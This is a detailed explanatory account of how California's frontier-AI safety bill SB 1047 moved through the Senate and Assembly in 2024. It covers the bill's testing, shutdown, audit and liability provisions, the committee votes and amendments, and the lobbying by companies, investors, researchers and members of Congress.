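# How SB 1047 Passed the California Legislature in 2024

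## The bill and its passage through the Senate, February to May 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic dangers and guard against them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it on May 21 and the Assembly passed it on August 28. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. The bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists ten amended versions, five from each house.

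Senator Scott Wiener had published an outline of SB 1047 five months earlier, in September 2023, as SB 294. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described SB 294 as an intent bill, a statement of aims introduced too late in the year to advance, which lawmakers use to gather comment before they write the full text. Under the outline, frontier AI companies would tell the state which dangers they were testing for and what they would do if warning signs appeared. A reviewing body would assess those plans and run its own audits. The outline also proposed strong liability for foreseeable harms, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and identity checks by cloud companies on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Most of this went into SB 1047, but by March 2024 the text left audits to the developers themselves,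 "as appropriate," instead of requiring independent ones.

Three groups sponsored the new bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes or backs a bill and works with its author, the legislator who carries it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is associated with the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI experts and executives ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth organization. Economic Security California Action backed the bill out of concern about market concentration, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. That concern explains parts of the bill that have little to do with catastrophe, such as a requirement that cloud companies and frontier developers publish their prices.

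### What the bill required

The duties fell on developers of "covered models." Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, put the threshold at 10^26 training operations, which would cost more than $100 million and exceed the training of any model then in existence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 text, gives the fullest early account of the other provisions. The critical harms it lists are mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable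 severity. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out, with a margin for safety, that its model would make such harms significantly easier to cause. If it could, it certified this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Later versions called this a limited duty exemption. If it could not, it had to secure the model against theft, keep the ability to shut down every copy, follow a written safety protocol, test the model again after training, and withhold release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

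The bill would create a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to receive the certifications, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on violations. Lawmakers removed this office from the bill in August. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the division within 72 hours. They could not stop employees from taking evidence of violations to the Attorney General, or retaliate against those who did. The Attorney General could sue, and a court could order anything from a temporary injunction to deletion of the model, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. CalCompute, the public computing cluster from the 2023 outline, would provide computing power to startups, researchers and community groups.

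### How a bill passes in California

A Senate bill goes first to one or more policy committees that specialize in its subject. SB 1047 went to two, Judiciary and Governmental Organization. Because it would cost the state money, it then went to the Appropriations Committee, which places expensive bills on a list called the suspense file and decides them together on a single day. Bills that the committee holds there usually die, and the rest go to a vote of the full Senate. Bills that pass then go through the same steps in the Assembly, with its own committees and floor vote. If the Assembly has changed the text, the bill returns to the Senate for concurrence, a vote on whether to accept the changes, before it goes to the governor.

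To pass on the floor, a bill needs votes from a majority of all members, not just those present, which is 21 of 40 in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2024) heads its analysis of an ordinary bill with the line "Vote: 21." A Senate bill with 20 ayes and no noes therefore fails, and not voting has the same effect as voting no.

The record of a vote does not distinguish members who were out of the room from those who disliked the bill but preferred not to say so, which makes every tally on SB 1047 harder to interpret. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024) includes an example from the day the Senate voted on SB 1047. In the first roll call on SB 1201, a bill by Senator María Elena Durazo on the disclosure of company owners, sixteen senators voted aye, nine voted no, and fifteen did not vote, leaving the bill five votes short.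 Durazo asked for a "call," which keeps a vote open while missing members return.

### The Senate committees

No senator voted against SB 1047 in committee. The vote totals below come from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). A committee, like the full house, needs a majority of its members to pass a bill.

| Date | Body | Ayes | Noes | Absent or not voting | Ayes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Judiciary | 9 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
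| April 23 | Governmental Organization | 11 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| May 16 | Appropriations | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 | 21 |

The Judiciary hearing left little time for spoken argument. Senator Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, allowed each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each, and limited later speakers to their names, affiliations and positions (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). The substantive arguments were in the written analysis, where committee staff presented the trade associations' objections and Wiener's answers, and added several objections of their own.

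A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would be obsolete within a year and that size is a poor stand-in for danger, since a small malicious model can do more harm than a large responsible one. Wiener replied that average performance rises predictably with computing power. He said that the largest models to date had used about 10^25 operations and that safety testing of them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so the next step up was the sensible place to begin testing. This argument supports testing large models but does not address the objection about small ones, which the bill covered only if they could be expected to match the performance of a model above the threshold on commonly used benchmarks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee sided partly with the critics on this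 provision and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, supported the bill but thought its definition of harm too narrow. It wanted the $500 million figure removed, because a developer can hardly estimate the cost of a future cyberattack in preliminary testing.

The coalition's sharpest objection was that a developer must train a model to learn whether it is safe, yet the bill prohibited training until the developer had found the model safe. The committee's staff replied, correctly, that this misread the text. The bill required developers to determine whether they could make the finding, and it allowed those who could not to train under safeguards. But the staff also predicted that most developers would be unable to make the finding before training. If so, most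 would have had to train under the full set of safeguards rather than qualify for the exemption.

The opponents had more success arguing that the bill was vague. Developers had to follow all "covered guidance," which included federal and state guidance, standards from standard-setting bodies, and practices "commonly or generally recognized" by experts in universities and nonprofits. The coalition said nobody could know what that included and asked the state to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work. Wiener had left the definition open on purpose because the field was still changing. The staff called the language "arguably overly vague," noted how often the word "reasonable" appeared, and recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on the language.

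Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, rejected the bill's premise and said it would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats," though it praised CalCompute. The staff contrasted this view with warnings from AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, who endorsed the bill. They also noted that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already promised the White House to test their systems before release and protect them from theft. Those promises suggest that the companies considered such precautions feasible. They are weaker evidence that the companies considered the bill's legal obligations workable, because a voluntary pledge requires no certification under penalty of perjury and carries no fine.

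At this stage, a friendly committee was pushing the bill toward more oversight. It asked for clearer language, and its staff also suggested a stronger role for the Frontier Model Division and the Attorney General, and perhaps mandatory audits by the government or accredited outsiders, close to what Wiener's 2023 outline had contained.

Wiener offered three of the five Senate amendments himself, on March 20, April 16 and April 30. The other two, on April 8 and May 16, followed the Judiciary and Appropriations votes. In the Judiciary round he accepted a new definition of artificial intelligence, which the committee had assembled from federal and international examples so that the dozens of AI bills then pending might share one. He also agreed to strike the words "in 2024" from the definition of a covered model, which the previous amendments had been meant to remove. Those words had set a fixed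 standard for comparison, what a model above the threshold could do in 2024, and cheaper models would meet it as training methods improved. Without them, the standard can be read as rising with the technology, which would keep more of those cheaper models outside the bill.

The Governmental Organization Committee vote was the first with a clear record of Republican support. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows nine Democrats and two Republicans voting in favor, and two Democrats and three Republicans absent.

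The bill faced a harder test in the Appropriations Committee. The committee voted 7–0 on May 6 to put it on the suspense file, a procedural step that gave little indication of members' views on its merits, and decided on it on May 16. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) covers 341 Senate bills from that day. The committee held dozens of them, including two of Wiener's own, on drug testing kits and psychedelic therapy, and an AI bill by Senator Angelique Ashby. It passed SB 1047 with amendments. According to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024), the five ayes were the Democrats Ashby, Josh Becker, Steven Bradford, Anna Caballero and Aisha Wahab, and the two members who did not vote were the Republicans Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto. Votes against bills were common in this committee, where many others passed 5–2 that day, but Jones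 and Seyarto withheld their support from SB 1047 without voting against it.

### The floor vote of May 21

The full Senate passed the bill on the night of Tuesday, May 21, with 32 ayes, eleven more than it needed. Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats, but at least one Republican probably voted aye, because one Democrat, Senator Ben Allen, seems to have been absent. He did not vote in any of that day's roll calls for which CalMatters lists votes by name, and Senator Nancy Skinner, who presented one of his bills in his place, mentioned a baby about to arrive. If he also missed the SB 1047 vote, he was one of the seven senators not voting. The next day, Economic Security California Action (2024) claimed "broad bipartisan support" for the bill. The support was bipartisan, with two Republican ayes in committee and perhaps one or more on the floor, but "broad" is generous because most Republicans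 evidently did not vote aye on the floor.

Senators did not accept every AI proposal that evening. Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas had a bill on self-checkout in stores that would have required an assessment before an employer brought in AI. Umberg, whose committee had passed SB 1047 without a dissenting vote, objected to those provisions, and the two negotiated until minutes before the debate. Smallwood-Cuevas agreed to replace the AI language with a 60-day notice to workers, and Umberg then supported the bill. Her measure would have affected large retail chains across the state, whereas SB 1047's author repeatedly said that his bill applied to a handful of companies and to models that nobody had yet built.

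Only nine associations were on record against the bill when the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard it: the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Software and Information Industry Association, the Association of National Advertisers, the Insights Association, the California Manufacturers and Technology Association and the Civil Justice Association of California. Forty-one organizations, counting the sponsors, supported it. The committee described the supporters as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations," but only one was a labor organization, a council of iron workers, and most were AI startups, small investors, safety research groups and student societies. None of the seven companies that had made promises to the White House was named on either side.

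Economic Security California Action wrote on May 22 of "heavy pushback from the tech industry," and Wiener told an Assembly committee on June 18 that heavy feedback on the bill had begun only about two months before. That would put the start in mid-April, after the Senate Judiciary Committee had voted on the bill and about a week before the Senate Governmental Organization Committee did.

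## The Assembly committees and the amendments, June to August 2024

Opposition to SB 1047 formed too late to matter much in the Senate, but it was well organized by the time the Assembly took up the bill. The Assembly amended the text on June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22, according to the version history in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote most of the June 20 changes, which on balance increased state oversight. The amendments printed on August 19 came out of the Appropriations Committee and removed much of that oversight.

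| Provision | June 5 text | June 20 text | August 19 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | Available | Removed | Removed |
| State overseer | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | Same division, in the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board | No division; the agency takes its main powers, under a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone a new developer | More than 25% of the original computing power | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The computing must also cost at least $10 million |
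| Shutdown duty | Most copies, with an exclusion for some licensed ones | Only copies the developer controls | Same |
| Outside audits | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory, under binding state rules |
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Fine for a violation that harms nobody | Possible | Possible | Only if it creates an imminent risk |

### The $100 million floor

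Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill on June 5, before any Assembly committee had heard it. He later told lawmakers that he was responding to people in the AI field, including open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. The amendments removed a performance comparison that could have brought smaller models under the bill. The new text covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

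The cost threshold gave start-ups a number they could check against their own budgets, and it removed the need to decide which benchmarks would count. It also meant the bill would cover fewer models as computing became cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $60 million, a model trained with that much computing would not be covered, however dangerous it was. Privacy committee staff recognized this problem and noted that a future legislature might have to lower the threshold.

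### The privacy committee's rewrite

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Her staff's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and proposed making several of them stricter. Wiener accepted all of the committee's amendments at the hearing on June 18.

The largest change removed the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) repeated the complaint it had made in the Senate about judging a model before training it, and this time the staff agreed that the provision was confusing. They added that a bill based on the danger of very large models had little reason to exempt some of them entirely. CalChamber's complaint therefore contributed to a stricter rule, which it probably did not want. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a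 safety protocol before training and assess the model's risks before release.

The committee also let the Frontier Model Division revise the computing threshold starting in 2027, though not the $100 million floor. The staff argued that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, or that models trained with a tenth as many, like the most advanced ones of 2024, might become dangerous as training methods improved. Because the division would now decide who fell under the law, the committee placed it under a Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, one each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would appoint one. Starting in 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before they used or released a covered model.

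The staff had more trouble with fine-tuning, which means giving a trained model further training on new data. The bill had to settle when responsibility for the result passed from the original developer to the company doing the fine-tuning. The new threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to make a model covered in the first place. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. They cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. They also cited OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as many. The committee kept the threshold and let the division adjust it later.

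Other amendments closed loopholes. Under the June 5 text, a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and argue that the copy was a "derivative," exempt from most of the rules. The text also required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff thought this might only require developers to try not to release it, so the committee wrote a plain prohibition. The bill also excluded harms that would have been nearly as easy to cause without the model. It might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people without it. The committee replaced that exclusion with a narrower one for information already available to the public.

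The committee limited the shutdown duty to training runs, models and modified copies under the developer's control. This was an important concession to open-source developers, who had feared that the bill would require them to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The June 5 text had tried to exclude some of those copies, in language that CalChamber called "unnecessarily difficult to interpret."

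### The June 18 hearing

CalMatters' transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows that few people in the room had had time to absorb the rewrite. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber said her organization was still reviewing it. Assemblymember Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, said people had gathered outside his office the day before, trying to work out what the amendments did. He did not think Wiener's aim was "crazy," and he doubted that Congress would act, but he wanted to hear from the companies first. Bauer-Kahan apologized for the schedule.

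Daylami acknowledged that the new structure was more straightforward. She mainly objected that the bill made developers liable for what other people did with their models, although developers are only one of the parties involved, along with the businesses that build on a model and the people who use it. She also said the shutdown rule had no limiting principle, so a developer might have to cut off harmless uses of a model along with dangerous ones. The committee's amendments had settled which copies a developer must be able to shut down but had not addressed this second objection.

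Wiener replied that he had rejected much harsher proposals. People in the AI field had urged him to require a government license for powerful models and to impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had acted reasonably. He had also refused to let private citizens sue under the bill. He argued that anyone injured with the help of an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, and that his bill's liability was far narrower. When Patterson asked whether the bill would prevent those other lawsuits, Wiener said it would not. His comparison was accurate, but the bill would add to the liability that developers already faced.

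Wiener also told the committee that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done its safety evaluation. The bill did not yet include that limit. The committee's analysis described court orders and damages as requiring actual harm or an imminent threat, but it listed civil fines separately, without that condition.

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, asked how long the safety tests would take. Wiener called on Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that researches how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Painter said METR took no position on legislation. His impression was that testing took "single-digit weeks" for models at the time and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testing would add a single-digit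 percentage to the cost at most.

Painter's figures were the most concrete evidence on cost that either side offered at the hearing, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that testing alone would stifle the industry. They covered only the time and money needed to gather early evidence that a model lacked a dangerous capability. They did not include audits, legal advice or the work of fixing a model that failed, and they did not address liability, which Wiener himself thought was the companies' real concern.

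The other opposition witness, a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company, conceded that the bill would not cover his firm's model. He worried that it would slow the large developers whose models small companies adapt, and that his own training costs might one day reach $100 million. He also feared liability if an arsonist used one of his forecasts to choose a dry day. The bill's high threshold for critical harm makes that last case very unlikely. His worry about small companies was harder to answer because it depended on how the large developers would respond.

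Irwin liked the idea of the Frontier Model Division but doubted that the state could hire the experts to run it, because she had seen how hard it was to recruit such people in cybersecurity. Wiener said the state would have to pay competitive salaries. He added that developers would now have to consider the division's guidance but not follow it, and that he expected further changes to the division.

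When the clerk called the roll, the bill had five votes, one short of a majority of the 11 members. Bauer-Kahan kept the vote open for absent colleagues, and it finished at 8–0. Open States lists the ayes as Bauer-Kahan, Irwin, Isaac Bryan, Josh Lowenthal, Liz Ortega, Chris Ward, Buffy Wicks and Lori Wilson, all Democrats. The three Republicans, Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, did not vote. LegiScan marks all three as absent, but Patterson and Hoover had questioned Wiener that afternoon, so their missing votes look more like reluctance than a scheduling conflict.

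### The Judiciary Committee

The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill on July 2. Wiener accepted its amendments, which reorganized the enforcement section and expanded the protections for whistleblowers, as he had promised the privacy committee. The July 3 text extended those protections beyond developers' employees to contractors, who would need their own internal reporting programs. This added paperwork for companies that didn't train models, and lawmakers cut it back six weeks later.

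Most of the debate, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), concerned liability. Laura Bennett of CalChamber said the bill made developers "guarantee" that they could prevent certain harms, and certify it under penalty of perjury. She compared this to making the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody would build a dangerous car with it. Wiener answered that the bill required an evaluation and reasonable steps to reduce any serious risk it found, not a guarantee, and that engine makers must also follow safety rules. He said the perjury provision punished deliberate lies, as on an application for a driver's license. He called talk of developers going to prison a scare tactic.

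Wiener's reading of the bill was more accurate. A developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which is a much weaker requirement than a promise that no harm would occur. But courts were less familiar with "reasonable assurance" than with the ordinary negligence standard, and a cautious company lawyer could reasonably have worried about how a judge would apply the phrase after a disaster.

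Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the data company Databricks, defended open-source models. He predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using foreign open-source models within a year, probably from China, which already had three of the best six by his lab's rankings. He also thought the tests were premature. He wanted the state to pay for research into reliable tests and publish them. He expected competition would then push companies to do well on the tests, and he thought lawmakers could require them later if companies ignored them.

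Meta, the largest developer of open-source models in the United States, raised similar objections. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger the open models start-ups use and "rely on standards that do not exist."

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization sponsored the bill, replied that voluntary testing depended on companies keeping their word, and that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams responsible for AI safety or ethics. Wiener added that Meta had publicly committed to the same kind of testing. That commitment weakens Meta's point about missing standards but does not address Stoica's prediction. A company that publishes a model cannot take it back, so it has more reason to fear blame for what others do with it than competitors that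 keep their models private. The bill required tests before release and reasonable safeguards, and both sides could only guess how much those requirements would have discouraged publication.

Patterson, who was sitting on the committee that day, supported testing but feared that the penalties might drive investment out of California. Wiener responded that the Attorney General's office had only enough staff to bring the most extreme cases, and that companies could not escape the law by moving, because the law applied to anyone doing business in the state. Patterson also asked whether Governor Gavin Newsom would support the bill. Wiener said he could not speak for the governor and would welcome his feedback.

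The committee passed the bill 9–1, with two members absent. The no vote was the first against SB 1047 in any committee of either house. LegiScan gives only the vote totals, not the name of the member who voted no.

### Anthropic's letter and the August 15 amendments

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, chaired by Buffy Wicks, who had voted for it in June. On July 23, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, wrote to Wicks that it did not support the bill as written but would if it were amended. Anthropic mainly wanted to keep the state from enforcing specific precautions before anything had gone wrong. It wanted the law to hold companies liable for catastrophes they caused, with the quality of a company's safety plan helping to determine whether it had taken reasonable care. It also asked lawmakers to abolish the Frontier Model Division and remove the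 references to perjury, the rules on published prices and the identity checks on large cloud customers.

CalChamber (2024) reported that the committee placed the bill on its suspense file in the first full week of August. The committee released it on August 15 by a vote of 11–3, with amendments that THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant. Nathan Calvin described each amendment in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

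Anthropic got much of what it had asked for. Lawmakers removed the perjury provision and the pricing rules. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout and made the quality of a developer's safety protocol evidence of such care. Anthropic got part of what it had requested on enforcement before harm. The amended bill no longer let the state fine a developer for a violation that neither caused harm nor created an imminent risk, but the state could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. Lawmakers removed the division from the bill but kept much of its authority. They refused to drop the identity checks on cloud customers.

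Removing the perjury provision mattered more politically than legally. Developers would now send the Attorney General "statements of compliance," and existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still apply to those statements. But Wiener had taken away opponents' argument that engineers might go to prison.

Abolishing the Frontier Model Division was a greater loss, because no office in the state government would now be devoted solely to frontier AI. Calvin attributed the change to worries about bureaucratic overhead. The amendments gave the division's most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. Irwin's question about where the state would find its experts applied to the agency as well. The amendments also expanded the supervising board from five members to nine, adding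 expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

The new rules on court orders were partly a simplification. The bill no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion of a model as remedies and relied on California's general law of injunctions, which lets a judge act when wrongful conduct threatens irreparable injury. A judge might still have ordered a company to take a model offline, but the Attorney General would have had to argue for that remedy without a statute that specifically mentioned it.

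For open-source developers and start-ups, the main gain was a permanent spending floor for fine-tuning. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could change that. The floor would have made little difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, the existing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, well above the new floor. The floor would protect developers if computing became cheaper or a future regulator lowered the operations threshold.

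Another amendment limited liability to harms that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled." If a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help, the developer would not be liable. This partly answered Bennett's objection about the engine.

Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, which the earlier version had required them to send only to the state. Auditors would have to follow binding rules and could be fined for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. The amendments also narrowed the exclusion for publicly available information, so that it would not cover a model that assembled a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers.

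Suppose a company spends $200 million, not counting labor, to develop a covered model. Under the June 20 text, it must list before training the tests that would give reasonable assurance that the model is safe enough. If it skips one of them, a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and releases the model, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the development cost, or $20 million, even if nobody is hurt. Under the August text, the company does not have to finalize its list of tests until it is ready to release the model. If it skips the same test and no harm or imminent risk follows, it owes no fine. If someone later uses the model to cause mass casualties, a court would consider whether a reasonable developer would have run the test, as well as the company's protocol and how seriously it had investigated the danger.

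A supporter of the June version could fairly say that this gutted the bill. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, and a company has less reason to run tedious tests if it can be fined only when a catastrophe has happened or is imminent. Calvin presented the changes as clarifications that kept the bill's protections, and he was largely right about the developer's duties. The company in the example still had to test its model, write and publish a protocol, submit to audits and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The August text was also close, on fines, to the bill Wiener had described to the privacy committee in June. But the state lost most of its power to punish a company that neglected those duties if no harm resulted. How much that matters depends on whether publication, audits and the fear of a later lawsuit would have kept companies careful.

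THE Journal expected the Assembly to vote on August 20, but the Assembly instead amended the bill once more, on August 22. That last round left the August 15 settlement in place. The text that both houses approved still had the reasonable care standard, the nine-member board and the $10 million floor, and did not restore the Frontier Model Division or the perjury provision.

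## The lobbying in August 2024

People outside the legislature wrote to lawmakers about SB 1047 while the Assembly was rewriting it. In early August, opponents wrote to Senator Scott Wiener and the Assembly. From August 15, several wrote directly to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto the bill, although the Assembly did not vote on it until August 28.

### Letters to the Legislature

Venture capital firms, which invest in start-ups, were among the first to lobby against the bill in August. On August 2 Andreessen Horowitz (2024), one of the largest, told Wiener that his bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Its partner Anjney Midha had warned on a podcast in June that the bill would set a precedent for other states. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that the investors had activated a network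 of AI companies. On August 6 NVCA (2024), the National Venture Capital Association, wrote to Buffy Wicks that the bill could stifle innovation and harm the state's economy. Her Appropriations Committee would decide on the bill nine days later. Wiener had defended the bill in late July at the headquarters of Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, said afterward that he had not changed his mind, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

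Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped organize an AI symposium for Newsom, published an opinion piece against the bill in *Fortune* on August 6. CalChamber quoted her three days later. Li argued that universities need access to other people's models and already have far less data and computing power than large companies, so a "kill switch" would set their students back further. The Assembly had limited the shutdown duty in June, so under the bill a university could have kept its own copy of a published model, but companies might still have stopped publishing models for universities to use.

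In a letter of August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study. She argued that reliable tests for catastrophic dangers did not yet exist and that the bill neglected harms already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Like Meta, she thought the bill would endanger open models. She did support CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

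Wiener answered Lofgren point by point on August 11. He wrote that the bill dealt with tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, and that other AI bills before the Legislature covered discrimination and deepfakes. Lofgren had said that the bill was moving quickly, and Wiener pointed out that he had published an outline almost a year earlier. His answer about testing was weaker. Lofgren had written that the federal guidance behind the bill did not exist, and he could cite only a detailed draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But the bill did not require developers to follow that guidance, so the lack of final standards made compliance uncertain but not impossible.

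Also on August 7, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, urged Newsom and the leaders of both houses to support the bill. Their co-signers were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. The four called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" because it required no license and relied on companies to assess their own risks. This description slightly understated the bill's demands, since the text at the time also required outside audits from 2028. They thought catastrophic risks from AI might emerge within years, and complained that AI systems posing such risks faced fewer rules than sandwich shops.

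### The turn to the governor

On August 15, the day the Appropriations Committee released the bill, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto it. The signers were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They acknowledged that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. They wrote before the committee acted, so they were criticizing a version of the bill that Wiener abandoned the same day.

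Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco, also came out against the bill on August 16. Her office's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) calls the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and refers readers to Li. Politico reported, as a possible motive, that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED, a San Francisco public radio station, that her position had "nothing to do with elections."

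Lofgren and Anna Eshoo appealed to the Assembly again on August 19, in a letter to Speaker Robert Rivas. They praised the amendments' new public reporting requirements but still asked the Legislature not to approve the bill. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to build them.

OpenAI entered the dispute on August 21, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener and sent copies to Newsom, the Senate leader and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because federal agencies had the expertise on weapons, and that states competing for the same scarce specialists would dilute that expertise. Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to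 SB 1047*, 2024).

Wiener was nearly right that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision of the bill. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the Board of Frontier Models, but only to argue that the federal government should do this work. He named no test or duty that OpenAI could not carry out. But Wiener went too far in suggesting that OpenAI therefore accepted those duties as "reasonable and implementable." OpenAI had little reason to discuss individual clauses if it thought the state should not legislate at all.

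Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the amended bill was halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed in July. Anthropic (2024) believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but added, "we are not certain of this." Amodei expected companies like his to be able to comply. He particularly valued the requirement that companies publish a safety plan and be honest about it, because nothing at the time prevented them from misleading the public about their plans. He still worried about court orders before any harm had occurred, the unclear division of power between auditors and the state, and the identity checks on cloud customers. He also blamed the bill's backers for some of the opposition, saying they had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late.

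LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* simply listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, more accurately wrote that the company "cautiously supported" it. Amodei thought the bill was probably worth having, but he did not ask Newsom to sign it.

Google and Meta also sent letters to Wiener, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom on August 22 to veto the bill if it passed. On August 23, a business coalition told the Assembly that the amendments left most of its core concerns unresolved, beginning with liability, in a letter published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). Four days later, groups from across the political spectrum objected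 that the bill still regulated the development of models, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

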